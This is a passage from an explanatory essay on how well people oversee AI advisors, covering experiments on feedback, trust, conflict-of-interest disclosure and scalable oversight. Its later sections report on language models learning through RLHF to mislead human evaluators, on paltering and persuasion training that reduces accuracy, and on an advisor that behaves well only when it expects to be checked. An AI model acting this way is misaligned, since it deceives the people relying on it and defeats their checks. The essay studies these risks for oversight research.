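| Unhelpful (always wrong) | 61% | 89% |

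Without feedback, students followed a model that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right all four times. Feedback made them much less willing to follow the unhelpful model, but 61% still did. Jones and colleagues estimated that only about 40% would have changed their answers by chance, given how unsure they were. On two-option questions, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the judge can choose the other answer, but most students evidently didn't use the unhelpful model this way.

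Since the two experiments took place at different times, something other than feedback could have caused the difference. The third experiment therefore randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also compared conversations with hints, in which the AI assistant only named an answer as correct. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI's advice on it was always wrong.

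| Fifth question | Persuaded after a helpful record | Persuaded after an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Again, the AI's record made a clear difference only when students got feedback. Conversations were much more persuasive than hints, but the record had a similar effect on both. Students may have learned whether the AI's answers were usually right, and its arguments may have made each answer more persuasive regardless of that record.

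The results also suggest that feedback on a good advisor can make its mistakes harder to catch. Students who had seen the helpful model proved right four times caught its error in the fifth conversation only 33% of the time, compared with 62% for students who had talked to an equally helpful model without feedback. With about 50 students in each group, a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Yet four right answers are weak evidence of reliability, because an advisor that is wrong half the time still has a 6% chance of being right four times in a row.

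In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online discussed questions they had answered with about 90% confidence. Their advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the researchers told both kinds of advisor which answers to defend. Everyone received feedback, and advisors had either a helpful or a mixed record. Across all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's assigned answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisors. In the fifth conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a helpful record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisors often couldn't explain why their assigned answer was right, which may have cancelled out the benefit of a good record.

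Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI advisors starts high and that feedback mainly reduces it. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people in either group who disagreed with it. The helpful group's 90% in the fifth conversation was not significantly higher. But GPT-5 was right more often in those first conversations than in the fifth, which could have hidden some growth in trust. An exploratory comparison found an increase from 74% in the mixed group's first conversation, when GPT-5 was also right about half the time, to the helpful group's 90%. Together with the third experiment, this suggests that a good record makes people rely on an AI advisor more.

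### When people can resist false claims

A judge could also learn about an advisor by noticing that some of its arguments are bad. Jones and colleagues tested whether people resisted false claims more than true ones. They combined the first and fifth conversations from the experiments in which the AI's track record couldn't explain a difference. When people initially disagreed with the AI, it persuaded 81% of them if it was right and 71% if it was wrong.

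That advantage depended on how confident people were in their first answer. At 50% confidence, the researchers' statistical model predicts that 83% of people would accept a true claim and 82% would accept a false one. At 90% confidence, it predicts 77% and 60%. The catch rate for false claims therefore rises from 18% to 40%, while the wrongful rejection rate for true claims rises only from 17% to 23%. Sensitivity increases from almost 0 to about 0.5, which is still low.

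Confidence protected people only when it was justified, and often it wasn't. People gave 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. The researchers chose questions that people find difficult, so people are probably better calibrated on many everyday questions.

People also needed to hear the argument to tell true advice from false. In the third experiment's groups without feedback, bare hints were no more persuasive when they were true (25%) than when they were false (32%). A conversation can expose a false claim. Across all four experiments, the language models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a true one. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and asked when it would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The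 answer is day 9, and when the language model had to argue for day 5, it conceded 54% of the time.

More capable models may give people fewer such clues. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 gave up most often. In the fifth conversation, human advisors who were right persuaded 65% of people, and those who were wrong persuaded 33%. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. The models could also have recognised that the wrong answers they argued for were wrong. A model that doesn't recognise its mistake may defend a wrong answer as well as a correct one.

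People who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade, but those who liked effortful thinking were slightly harder. Flattery in the AI's opening message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success, after adjusting for how the participant had started the conversation. The study did not randomize flattery, so it may not have caused the difference.

### Knowing that an advisor is unreliable and following it anyway

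People's opinions of the AI often reflected its errors better than their decisions did. In the first experiment, students with the unhelpful model rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet 61% followed it in the fifth conversation. In the second, students who never saw the right answers still said the helpful model was wrong less often than the other two (3.0 versus 4.0 for each, also out of seven), but they followed all three about equally.

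The same students had also resisted many of the unhelpful model's claims in the first four conversations. When they disagreed with a model, the unhelpful one persuaded them 53% of the time and the helpful one 83%. But this scepticism didn't carry over to the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. They also knew little about the fifth question, so they had fewer grounds for resisting.

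The donation study found the opposite mismatch between ratings and influence, so overseers' stated trust in a system is a poor guide to how often they approve its mistakes. The students also couldn't tell why the unhelpful model was wrong. In the first experiment, they thought it almost equally likely that the model was making honest errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

### Why the earlier studies found learning without feedback

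Pescetelli and Yeung's account predicts the students' failure to learn without feedback, although this failure seems to conflict with the two earlier studies. Each student's first four conversations covered two confident answers that were right and two that were wrong. The helpful model agreed with the right answers and disagreed with the wrong ones, and the unhelpful model did the opposite. Students without feedback couldn't tell which of their answers were right, so they saw only that the model agreed with two of their confident answers and disagreed with two, whichever model they had.

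Jones and colleagues balanced the questions this way to keep participants from inferring the model's accuracy from how often it agreed with them. The balancing also meant that confidence did not indicate who was right, whereas people in the dots task were generally more confident when they were right. Participants in the dots task also had about 100 trials with each advisor, while those in the Jones study had four conversations before the final test, which would have revealed little about the model's accuracy even without the balancing.

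The kind of advice may also have mattered, because a date can be obviously wrong, but when there are only two options, both usually seem possible. A language model's explanation can also make an implausible answer sound reasonable.

So the results show only that people don't learn without feedback when agreement is uninformative and the advisor's arguments are their only clue. An overseer who knows the subject reasonably well, and whose mistakes differ from the AI system's, could learn something about the system's reliability over hundreds of answers. An overseer who knows too little to be sure of anything would be in much the same position as the students.

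### When errors are rare

An unhelpful model that is wrong every time gives itself away after a few answers if the judge gets feedback. An advisor that is almost always right is much harder to assess. Suppose an AI system is wrong once in 100 answers on average, and an overseer checks 50 randomly chosen answers against the truth. The chance that she finds no errors is

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605

or about 60%. The table shows how likely she is to find no errors for several error rates.

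| True error rate | No errors in 50 checks | No errors in 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 22% |
| 1% | 61% | 5% |
| 2% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 8% | almost 0% |

Fifty checks without an error are therefore good evidence against an error rate well above 5%, but they hardly distinguish 1% from 0.1%. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, the overseer needs a run of correct answers so long that a system with a 1% error rate would produce it at most 5% of the time. The number of checks, n, has to satisfy

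0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives 299, or about 300. As a rule of thumb, after n checks without an error she can be 95% sure that the error rate is below 3/n. If each check takes ten minutes, 300 of them take 50 hours.

Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 checks without an error. If the overseer finds one error, she needs about 473 checks in total to reach the same conclusion. The old checks may no longer apply if the developer replaces the system with a new version.

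Learning to recognise errors takes longer still, because the overseer has to see some first. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to interpret an AI system's confidence over 50 trials, in which the system was wrong about 25 times. At an error rate of 1%, an overseer would have to check about 2,500 answers to see as many errors. Nearly all the answers she saw would be correct, and in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, four correct answers were enough to make students much more likely to accept a wrong one.

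### Delayed and selective feedback

Outside the laboratory, feedback is rarely as quick and clear as it was in these experiments. As Jones and colleagues point out, the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear, and other factors may affect them too. Because their experiments gave people either immediate feedback or none, we can't tell from them how much people would learn from delayed or unclear feedback.

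Errors accumulate while feedback is delayed. Suppose a reviewer judges 40 answers a day and learns the outcome of each after 20 working days. By the time she hears about the first day's answers, she has judged about 800. At an error rate of 1%, that means about eight errors. She may no longer remember why she approved a particular answer, and the developer may have changed the system since.

Wrong answers also may not cause visible harm. Suppose a wrong answer about warfarin leads to noticeable bleeding in only one patient in ten. If the reviewer approves everything and 1% of the answers are wrong, one approval in 1,000 leads to visible harm. To be 95% sure from outcomes alone that the error rate is below 1%, she would need to follow about 3,000 patients without seeing any such harm. This would be even harder in practice, because some patients on warfarin bleed even when the advice was right.

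Feedback is selective when the overseer's own decisions determine which answers she later learns were right or wrong. The sceptical reviewer of 100 medical answers rejected four of the five wrong answers and ten of the 95 right ones. Her estimate of the system's reliability depends on which of these outcomes she sees.

| Answers whose outcome she learns | Number of answers | Wrong answers | Apparent error rate |
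|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Only those she rejected | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| Only those she approved | 86 | 1 | 1.2% |

Selective feedback can also distort a pharmacist's view of her own mistakes. If she rechecks only the answers she rejects, she learns that ten of her 14 rejections were unnecessary but never learns about the wrong answer she approved. She might reasonably become less suspicious, and would then miss more errors. If she hears only about approved answers that harmed patients, the only mistakes she learns about are wrong answers she approved. She might then become more suspicious and never find out how many right answers she rejects.

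Overseers can make the problem worse by choosing badly what to check. Sah and colleagues' participants, for example, bought less feedback on confident advisors. But targeted checks can also help an overseer quickly learn where a system is weak. Suppose 2% of questions are about drug interactions, and the system gets 30% of those wrong. A random sample of 300 answers would include about six of these questions and reveal about two errors on them. Checking 50 drug-interaction questions would reveal about 15. The overseer would be wrong, though, to treat 30% as the system's overall error rate.

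To estimate how many errors the sceptical reviewer misses, the hospital also needs to check a random sample of the answers she approves. Suppose she handles 10,000 answers at the same rates. She rejects 1,400, of which 400 are wrong, and approves 8,600, of which 100 are wrong. If the pharmacist rechecks all the rejected answers and a random tenth of the approved ones, he can expect to find about ten errors in the approved sample. Multiplying by ten gives an estimated 100 missed errors, so she catches about 400 of the 500 errors, a catch rate of 80%.

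Feedback on only some answers can still help people decide whom to trust. Pescetelli and Yeung ran computer simulations of groups whose members advised each other and learned whom to trust. Without feedback, members came to place more trust in those who shared their biases than in equally accurate members who didn't. More frequent feedback weakened this preference. However, feedback in the simulations arrived at random. Random checks are a good guide to an advisor's unchecked answers only if the advisor doesn't behave better when it can predict a check.

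## Advisors whose interests differ from the judge's

An advisor has a reason to behave better under a predictable check only if it has a goal other than helping the judge be accurate. An advisor errs when it aims at the right answer and misses, as the person behind advisor K did in dating the Suez Canal to 1830. It misleads when its advice serves a goal that the judge's mistake would advance, as when an estate agent overstates the value of a house because his commission depends on the price. The judge often can't tell which has happened, as the students in the study by Jones and colleagues couldn't, but some defences against error fail against an advisor that misleads.

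### Why averaging stops working

Suppose a buyer's estimate of a house's value is typically off by £30,000. She asks nine friends who are as skilled as she is and whose errors are independent. Some guess too high and others too low, so their average is typically off by only £10,000. Now suppose she instead asks nine equally skilled estate agents, who each add £40,000 to their honest estimates. Averaging still reduces their random errors, but it doesn't remove the £40,000, so the average is typically off by about £41,000. A single agent would typically be off by £50,000, so asking eight more reduces the error by only about £9,000.

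If B is the amount that the advisor adds, the best weight becomes

J² / (J² + A² + B²)

where J and A are the typical errors of the judge and the advisor, as before. For one agent, this is 0.26 instead of 0.5. A buyer who simply averages her estimate with his has a typical error of £29,200, hardly better than the £30,000 she started with. At a weight of 0.26 her error is £25,700, and with an honest advisor it would have been £21,200.

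If the judge knew that the agent always adds £40,000, she could subtract it and lose nothing. In practice she has to guess, and the agent can adapt to her guess. To raise her final estimate by £20,000, he has to add £40,000 if he expects her to give his advice a weight of 0.5, and £80,000 if he expects a weight of 0.25. A fixed discount therefore protects her only if he doesn't anticipate it, or if he fears she would notice a larger exaggeration.

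When an overseer approves or rejects an advisor's answers, the share of honest errors she catches may overstate the share of deliberate errors she would catch. An honest advisor makes mistakes on questions that are hard for the advisor, some of which the overseer may find easy, whereas a misleading advisor has an incentive to be wrong where the overseer is least likely to notice.

### Discounting as a precaution

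In the doctoral thesis *Exploring Social Metacognition*, Jaquiery (2021) argues that egocentric discounting is a sensible response to three risks: the advisor may be trying to mislead, may have put little work into the advice, or may mean something different from what the judge understands. Discounting lowers accuracy in experiments where the advice is honest and careful, but participants bring habits they formed outside the laboratory, where advice is often dishonest or careless.

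In the chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, Jaquiery simulated populations of 1,000 agents over 100 generations to test whether such habits could evolve. Each agent made 60 estimates and combined each one with another agent's estimate, always using the same inherited weight. More accurate agents were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring inherited the weight, occasionally with a small mutation. In longer runs where all advice was honest, the population settled at the best weight, 0.5.

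In the first scenario, advisors occasionally gave an extreme answer on the wrong side of the truth. When they did this on only 0.6–0.9% of decisions, the average weight of advice fell to between 0.2 and 0.3, about what Yaniv found in his students. At those rates, 58–70% of agents would never receive misleading advice. In the second scenario, the advice was honest but careless, and about 30% more error had the same effect. Discounting also evolved in the third scenario, where everyone was honest and equally able, but some agents exaggerated their confidence and all agents interpreted others' confidence as if it were on their own scale.

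The best-weight formula also predicts discounting in the first two scenarios, but much less than the simulations do. An advisor with 30% more error than the judge should get a weight of 0.37. The misleading answers were off by nearly four times the usual error, but if 0.9% of answers were misleading, the best weight would fall only to about 0.47. This gap is one reason to be cautious about the exact rates in the simulations. Another is that the agents got no feedback, couldn't tell advisors apart and never noticed when advice was implausible.

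Hugo Mercier made a similar evolutionary argument in a 2011 exchange with Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel about their paper *Exploiting the wisdom of others*. He thought the argument was compatible with Yaniv's view that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. Yaniv proposed testing the argument by promising advisors a bonus that depends on how well the judge does. If distrust causes discounting, judges should stop discounting when they know about the bonus. Mercier replied that they might continue anyway, because human minds may not be equipped for perfectly shared interests. He may be right, but his reply makes the evolutionary explanation hard to refute.

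A study by Soll and Mannes (2011) gives some support to the idea that people favor their own estimates simply because they are their own. For some questions, the researchers secretly swapped the labels, so that people saw their own first estimate as the advice and the advice as their own estimate. People gave more weight to whichever number was labeled as their own. If they had been relying on remembered reasons, they should have given their real estimates just as much weight when those were labeled as advice.

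People can also adjust their suspicion to the situation. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, the next chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, reports two experiments in which participants estimated the dates of events. They read that some advisors would give the best advice they could and that others might sometimes try to mislead them. In fact, the computer generated all the advice the same way, close to the right date. Participants rated how honest each piece of advice seemed before giving a final estimate, and never saw the right dates in the main part of the experiment. They had one advisor of each kind in the first experiment and got a new advisor for every question in the second.

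| Weight of advice | Same two advisors (17 people) | New advisor each time (46 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice rated deceptive | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Advice rated possibly deceptive | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Advice rated honest | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Rated honest, advisor described as honest | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Rated honest, advisor described as possibly misleading | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Participants called more of the advice deceptive when the description included a warning. They also gave less weight to advice from a suspect advisor, even when they thought that particular advice was honest. Such suspicion can be justified. In Watson and Morgan's two-player online task, reported in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, competition between the players encouraged dishonest advice and reduced its influence.

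### When the advisor knows much more

Participants in Jaquiery's experiments were more likely to call advice deceptive the further it was from their own first estimate. Since all the advice was equally good, they were partly mistaking their own errors for the advisor's dishonesty. In the larger experiment, advice from supposedly honest advisors reduced participants' average error by 5.0 years, and advice from suspect advisors reduced it by 3.3 years. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

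This kind of check works less well the more the advisor knows, because a well-informed advisor's correct answers will often be far from the judge's own estimate, while its misleading answers can be close enough to seem plausible. Discounting a better advisor also loses more accuracy. If a judge is typically off by 30 kilometres, an equally accurate advisor would have to mislead her by 100 kilometres on about 5% of questions to justify a weight of 0.39. An advisor that is typically off by only 10 kilometres would have to do so on about 13%. A judge who discounts a much better advisor as heavily as she would a peer is therefore either wasting good advice or assuming that the advisor misleads her more often than a peer would.

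### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Another possible protection is to tell the judge about the advisor's interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students and six jars, each holding between $10 and $30 in coins. Advisors knew this range and could examine each jar closely. Judges received an advisor's written suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and estimated its value. They earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate.

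Some advisors also earned more when the judge was accurate, and the judge knew this. The others earned more the further the judge's estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50. In half of the groups with these conflicted advisors, the judge saw a note in large bold type below the suggestion explaining how the advisor was paid. All advisors wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the researchers could measure how much each one exaggerated.

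| Average | Shared interest | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Exaggeration | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Judge's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Distance between estimate and suggestion | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Judge's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
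| Judge's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisors' exaggeration. Their suggestions rose by $4.00, while the gap between the suggestions and the judges' estimates grew by only $2.47, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Judges made larger errors with disclosure than without it. They also earned less, though that difference was just short of statistical significance.

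Cain and colleagues give two reasons why disclosure could make advisors exaggerate more. Advisors may expect the judge to discount their advice and overstate it to compensate, just as the estate agent did. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. An AI system may not feel guilt, but training could still teach it to compensate. If raters discount what it writes, more strongly worded answers might get higher ratings.

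One flaw in the test was that most people underestimated the coin jars, whose true value averaged $18.16, so some of the exaggerated advice happened to be close to the truth. With disclosure, the judges' average estimate was almost exactly right, but they lost money because their individual estimates were far off in both directions. When Cain and colleagues measured errors against the average private estimate of the advisors who shared the judges' interests, disclosure still increased the errors, from $4.52 to $6.20.

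The experiment also bears on Yaniv's proposed test. When judges knew that their advisor shared their interest, their estimates still differed from the advisor's suggestion by $3.61 on average. This suggests that judges discount advice even when they don't distrust the advisor, but the evidence is weak because the judges gave no first estimates, which are needed to calculate a weight of advice.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a follow-up in which 261 people played the same roles, but with house prices. Each judge kept the same advisor for four rounds and had detailed information about the houses, which had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000. Advisors with a shared interest suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a conflict of interest suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. Judges did discount the advice significantly after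 disclosure this time, but disclosure affected earnings much as before.

Even warning people which way a source wants to push their answers may not help. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested number that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the number came from someone who wanted their answer too high, or too low. Others read that it was random, or that its source "may have been trying" to influence them. The suggested numbers strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A standing notice that an AI system can make mistakes is even vaguer than these warnings.

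Later work qualifies this finding but does not overturn it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) further examines how disclosure can make advice more biased through exaggeration and moral licensing. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reports six experiments showing that people can trust an advisor less after disclosure yet feel more pressure to comply, because refusing would deny the advisor a known benefit. According to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020), disclosure helped in some experiments, but often because they made it unrealistically clear that the advisor was lying on purpose.

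### Training on human approval

An AI system can mislead people without anyone intending it, because training on approval favours wrong answers that raters fail to spot. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers in 100. Ten are obvious mistakes, of which raters catch 80%, and ten are subtle, of which they catch 20%. Overall, raters catch 50% of the wrong answers and approve the other ten. If training fixes eight of the obvious mistakes, the catch rate falls to 30%, but raters approve only 8.4 wrong answers on average, so the model has improved. If training instead makes those eight mistakes subtle, the catch rate falls to 26% and raters approve 14.8 wrong answers on average.

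*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this second pattern in two small language models. One answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both with automatic stand-ins for human raters. For the story questions, they used two scoring models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests.

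People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per story question and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Training raised their approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right.

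| Task and training signal | Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they didn't fall merely because training had removed the easy errors. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the later answers, so they hadn't become lazier. They had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not simply more accepting. With the general preference signal, the model was right about half the time before and after training, and the error rates imply that evaluators' sensitivity fell from roughly 0.5 to 0.1.

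Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that uses a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading answers that arise as a by-product of training.

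*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that flaws in the set-up probably explain much of the result. The training program cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answers to 86–88% of the questions. The scoring models never saw the stories, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general preference signal, a newer model and full stories for both the model and the scorer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

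The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, whose inputs had been cut less often. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed near chance, but it still didn't gain reward by becoming less accurate. The original result may therefore also depend on the older model. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen's team defended withholding the story from the scorer, saying this realistically imitates raters who have no time to check long sources.

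Given the critique, we can't safely assume the effect would be as large in ordinary training. But the case that matters most for oversight remains untested. A more capable AI advising a human may have the information needed to find the right answer when the human doesn't. In the original study, neither the model nor the scorer had that information, and in the corrected version both did. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

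Two later studies of other models point the same way, though neither measured catch rates. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to over 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) examined models trained specifically to persuade. Where this training made them more persuasive, it tended to make their claims less accurate.

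### An advisor that is right whenever anyone checks

Checking an advisor's past answers helps only if honest and misleading advisors would do differently on the checks. After n checked answers, all of them right,

odds that the advisor misleads = earlier odds × (m / h)ⁿ

where m is the chance that a misleading advisor gets a checked question right, and h is the same chance for an honest advisor. If m is 60% and h is 99%, ten right answers reduce the odds about 150-fold. If a misleading advisor is also right on 99% of checked questions, m/h is 1 and the odds never change, however many answers the judge checks. The 300 checks without an error that would show an honest advisor to be wrong less than 1% of the time then reveal nothing about the answers nobody checks.

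People seem to trust advisors with clean records even when those advisors might gain by misleading them. In Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, senders and receivers played a game of 20 rounds in which the fifth counted more than the others. In each round, the sender made a claim about something only the sender knew, and the receiver stated a belief and then learned whether the claim was true. Some senders always told the truth, and the rest gained when the receiver was wrong. About a quarter of the time, these opposed senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. This earned them more than any other observed strategy, because most receivers who had not yet seen a lie were no more cautious in the fifth round.

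The receivers knew which round mattered most and that some senders were working against them. An overseer may know neither, and a good record can make her less careful, as it did for the students who had seen a helpful model proved right four times. This limits what she can conclude from a clean record, though it isn't evidence that any particular AI system behaves well only when checked. If the advisor can tell checks from ordinary use, the overseer has to evaluate the answer itself, which she may not know enough to do, or get help from someone with a reason to expose the advisor's mistakes, as in debate.

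## Experiments with one AI advisor that is usually right

Most overseers have one AI system that is usually right and no second advisor to expose its mistakes. They can question it, look things up or accept its answer. An early experiment on this kind of oversight had an encouraging result.

### People who beat both the model and themselves

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which an AI system does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the system without expert help, and experts then judge how well they did. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by replacing the experts with existing questions that had known answers.

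Their AI system was a chatbot that is weak by today's standards. Five people used it to answer 100 four-option exam questions on subjects such as law and sociology. Another five answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story. Participants could ask the chatbot anything and restart the conversation to clear its memory. They later answered a separate set of questions without it.

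| Share of questions answered correctly | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for expert performance | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot scored about ten percentage points above its own best score on both tasks. Those who answered exam questions wrote in their notes that they had learned to trust the chatbot's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions before asking about the question itself. Some asked about each option in a separate conversation to see whether the chatbot's answers were consistent. Those who worked with the stories asked for quotations and then searched the text for them.

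The experiment was small, and Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who scored higher without help (84% and 89%) than the chatbot did. Leaving them out fits the sandwiching design but makes it harder to see when the chatbot fails to help. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which overseers usually can't do. This probably didn't matter much, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the task.

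Participants were also too sure of their answers. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four remaining participants' exam answers, weighting each by its confidence, the group was 99% confident on 84 of the 100 questions but right on only 81% of those.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues thought the participants' questioning had contributed to their success. But in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues (2025) examined the transcripts and found that participants sent more messages on exam questions they ultimately got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). Participants did best on questions where they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

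Long conversations didn't necessarily cause the errors, because people probably ask more about harder questions. But the pattern fits a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and defer to the chatbot on the rest. Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share q of those. The judge improves on the model only where she knows the answer and the model gets it wrong, so

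gain over the model alone = k(1 − q)

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment got 57.2% of the exam questions right alone. If they guessed among the four options whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers. Keeping those answers and using the chatbot's for the rest would produce their whole ten-point gain over the chatbot if it was right on 77% of the questions they knew. That is plausible, since the chatbot scored 66% overall, and questions that ordinary people can answer are probably easier for it too. Participants could therefore have beaten the chatbot without spotting any flaws in its reasoning.

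The gain shrinks as the model learns what the judge already knows.

| Model's accuracy on the questions the judge knows | Gain if the judge knows 43% of the answers |
|---|---|
| 77% | 9.9 points |
| 90% | 4.3 points |
| 99% | 0.4 points |

The judge is no worse at her job in the last row, but the model's remaining errors are on questions she can't answer. She defers to the model on those questions, so she catches none of these errors.

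On the story questions, however, participants had little knowledge to fall back on because they hadn't read the stories, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and accuracy. The gain on these questions more likely came from checking quotations against the text. Such checking requires a source that the overseer can search and trust, which the warfarin reviewer doesn't have in front of her.

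A larger experiment, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), shows how much the model's ability matters. In it, 650 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone, some with GPT-4o and some with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The table averages the results over all 396 questions.

| Share of questions answered correctly | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
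| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| Model alone, answering with one letter | 71% | 39% |
| Model alone, answering freely | 87% | 64% |
| People with the model | 78% | 69–73% |

People with the weaker model did better than that model alone, but people with the stronger model did worse than it did alone. The test format also makes a large difference. The 71% that Riedl and Weidmann reported for GPT-4o alone, on questions in the same subjects, matches its score when it could answer only with a letter. People talking to GPT-4o may therefore have outscored it only because the test understated what it could do. This objection applies less to Bowman and colleagues' best chatbot score, because the chatbot reasoned before answering.

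Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that people got wrong while using it. GPT-4o had given people the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, so rejecting good answers wasn't the main reason they did worse than GPT-4o alone. In most of the other conversations, people had asked a different or incomplete question. A reviewer who reads a finished answer doesn't have that problem, so the experiment is better evidence about using a chatbot than about approving its work.

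### Judges who rarely know the answer

Recchia and colleagues then tested judges who could seldom rely on their own knowledge. They gave each of 192 people four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language that few people know. The advisor was GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

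Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. They first estimated the probability of each answer, then questioned the model for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes, and then gave new estimates. They couldn't use the internet, but they had instructions based on strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful.

Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% after them (95% confidence interval 68% to 74%), but accepting all of the model's original answers would have given 75%. The improvement depended on having an advisor that was usually right. In the consultancy part of the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where a single AI system argued for one answer, judges were right 51.25% of the time beforehand and 48.75% afterwards.

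Participants moved toward the model's wrong answers, though less than toward its right ones. The average shift would take someone from 50% to 69% sure of a wrong answer, or to 82% sure of a right one. Both are above 50%, so a participant with no opinion of her own would usually have accepted either answer.

The break-even rule shows why the participants' overrides lowered accuracy. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly, a catch rate of about 38%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 103 of the model's 576 right answers, a wrongful rejection rate of 18%. The catch rate was therefore 2.1 times the wrongful rejection rate, but with an advisor that is right 75% of the time, it has to be more than 3 times as high for overrides to raise accuracy.

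Participants had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their sensitivity was about 0.6, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the people who judged used cars. Their overrides would have been worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did between 1.4 and 3.9 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

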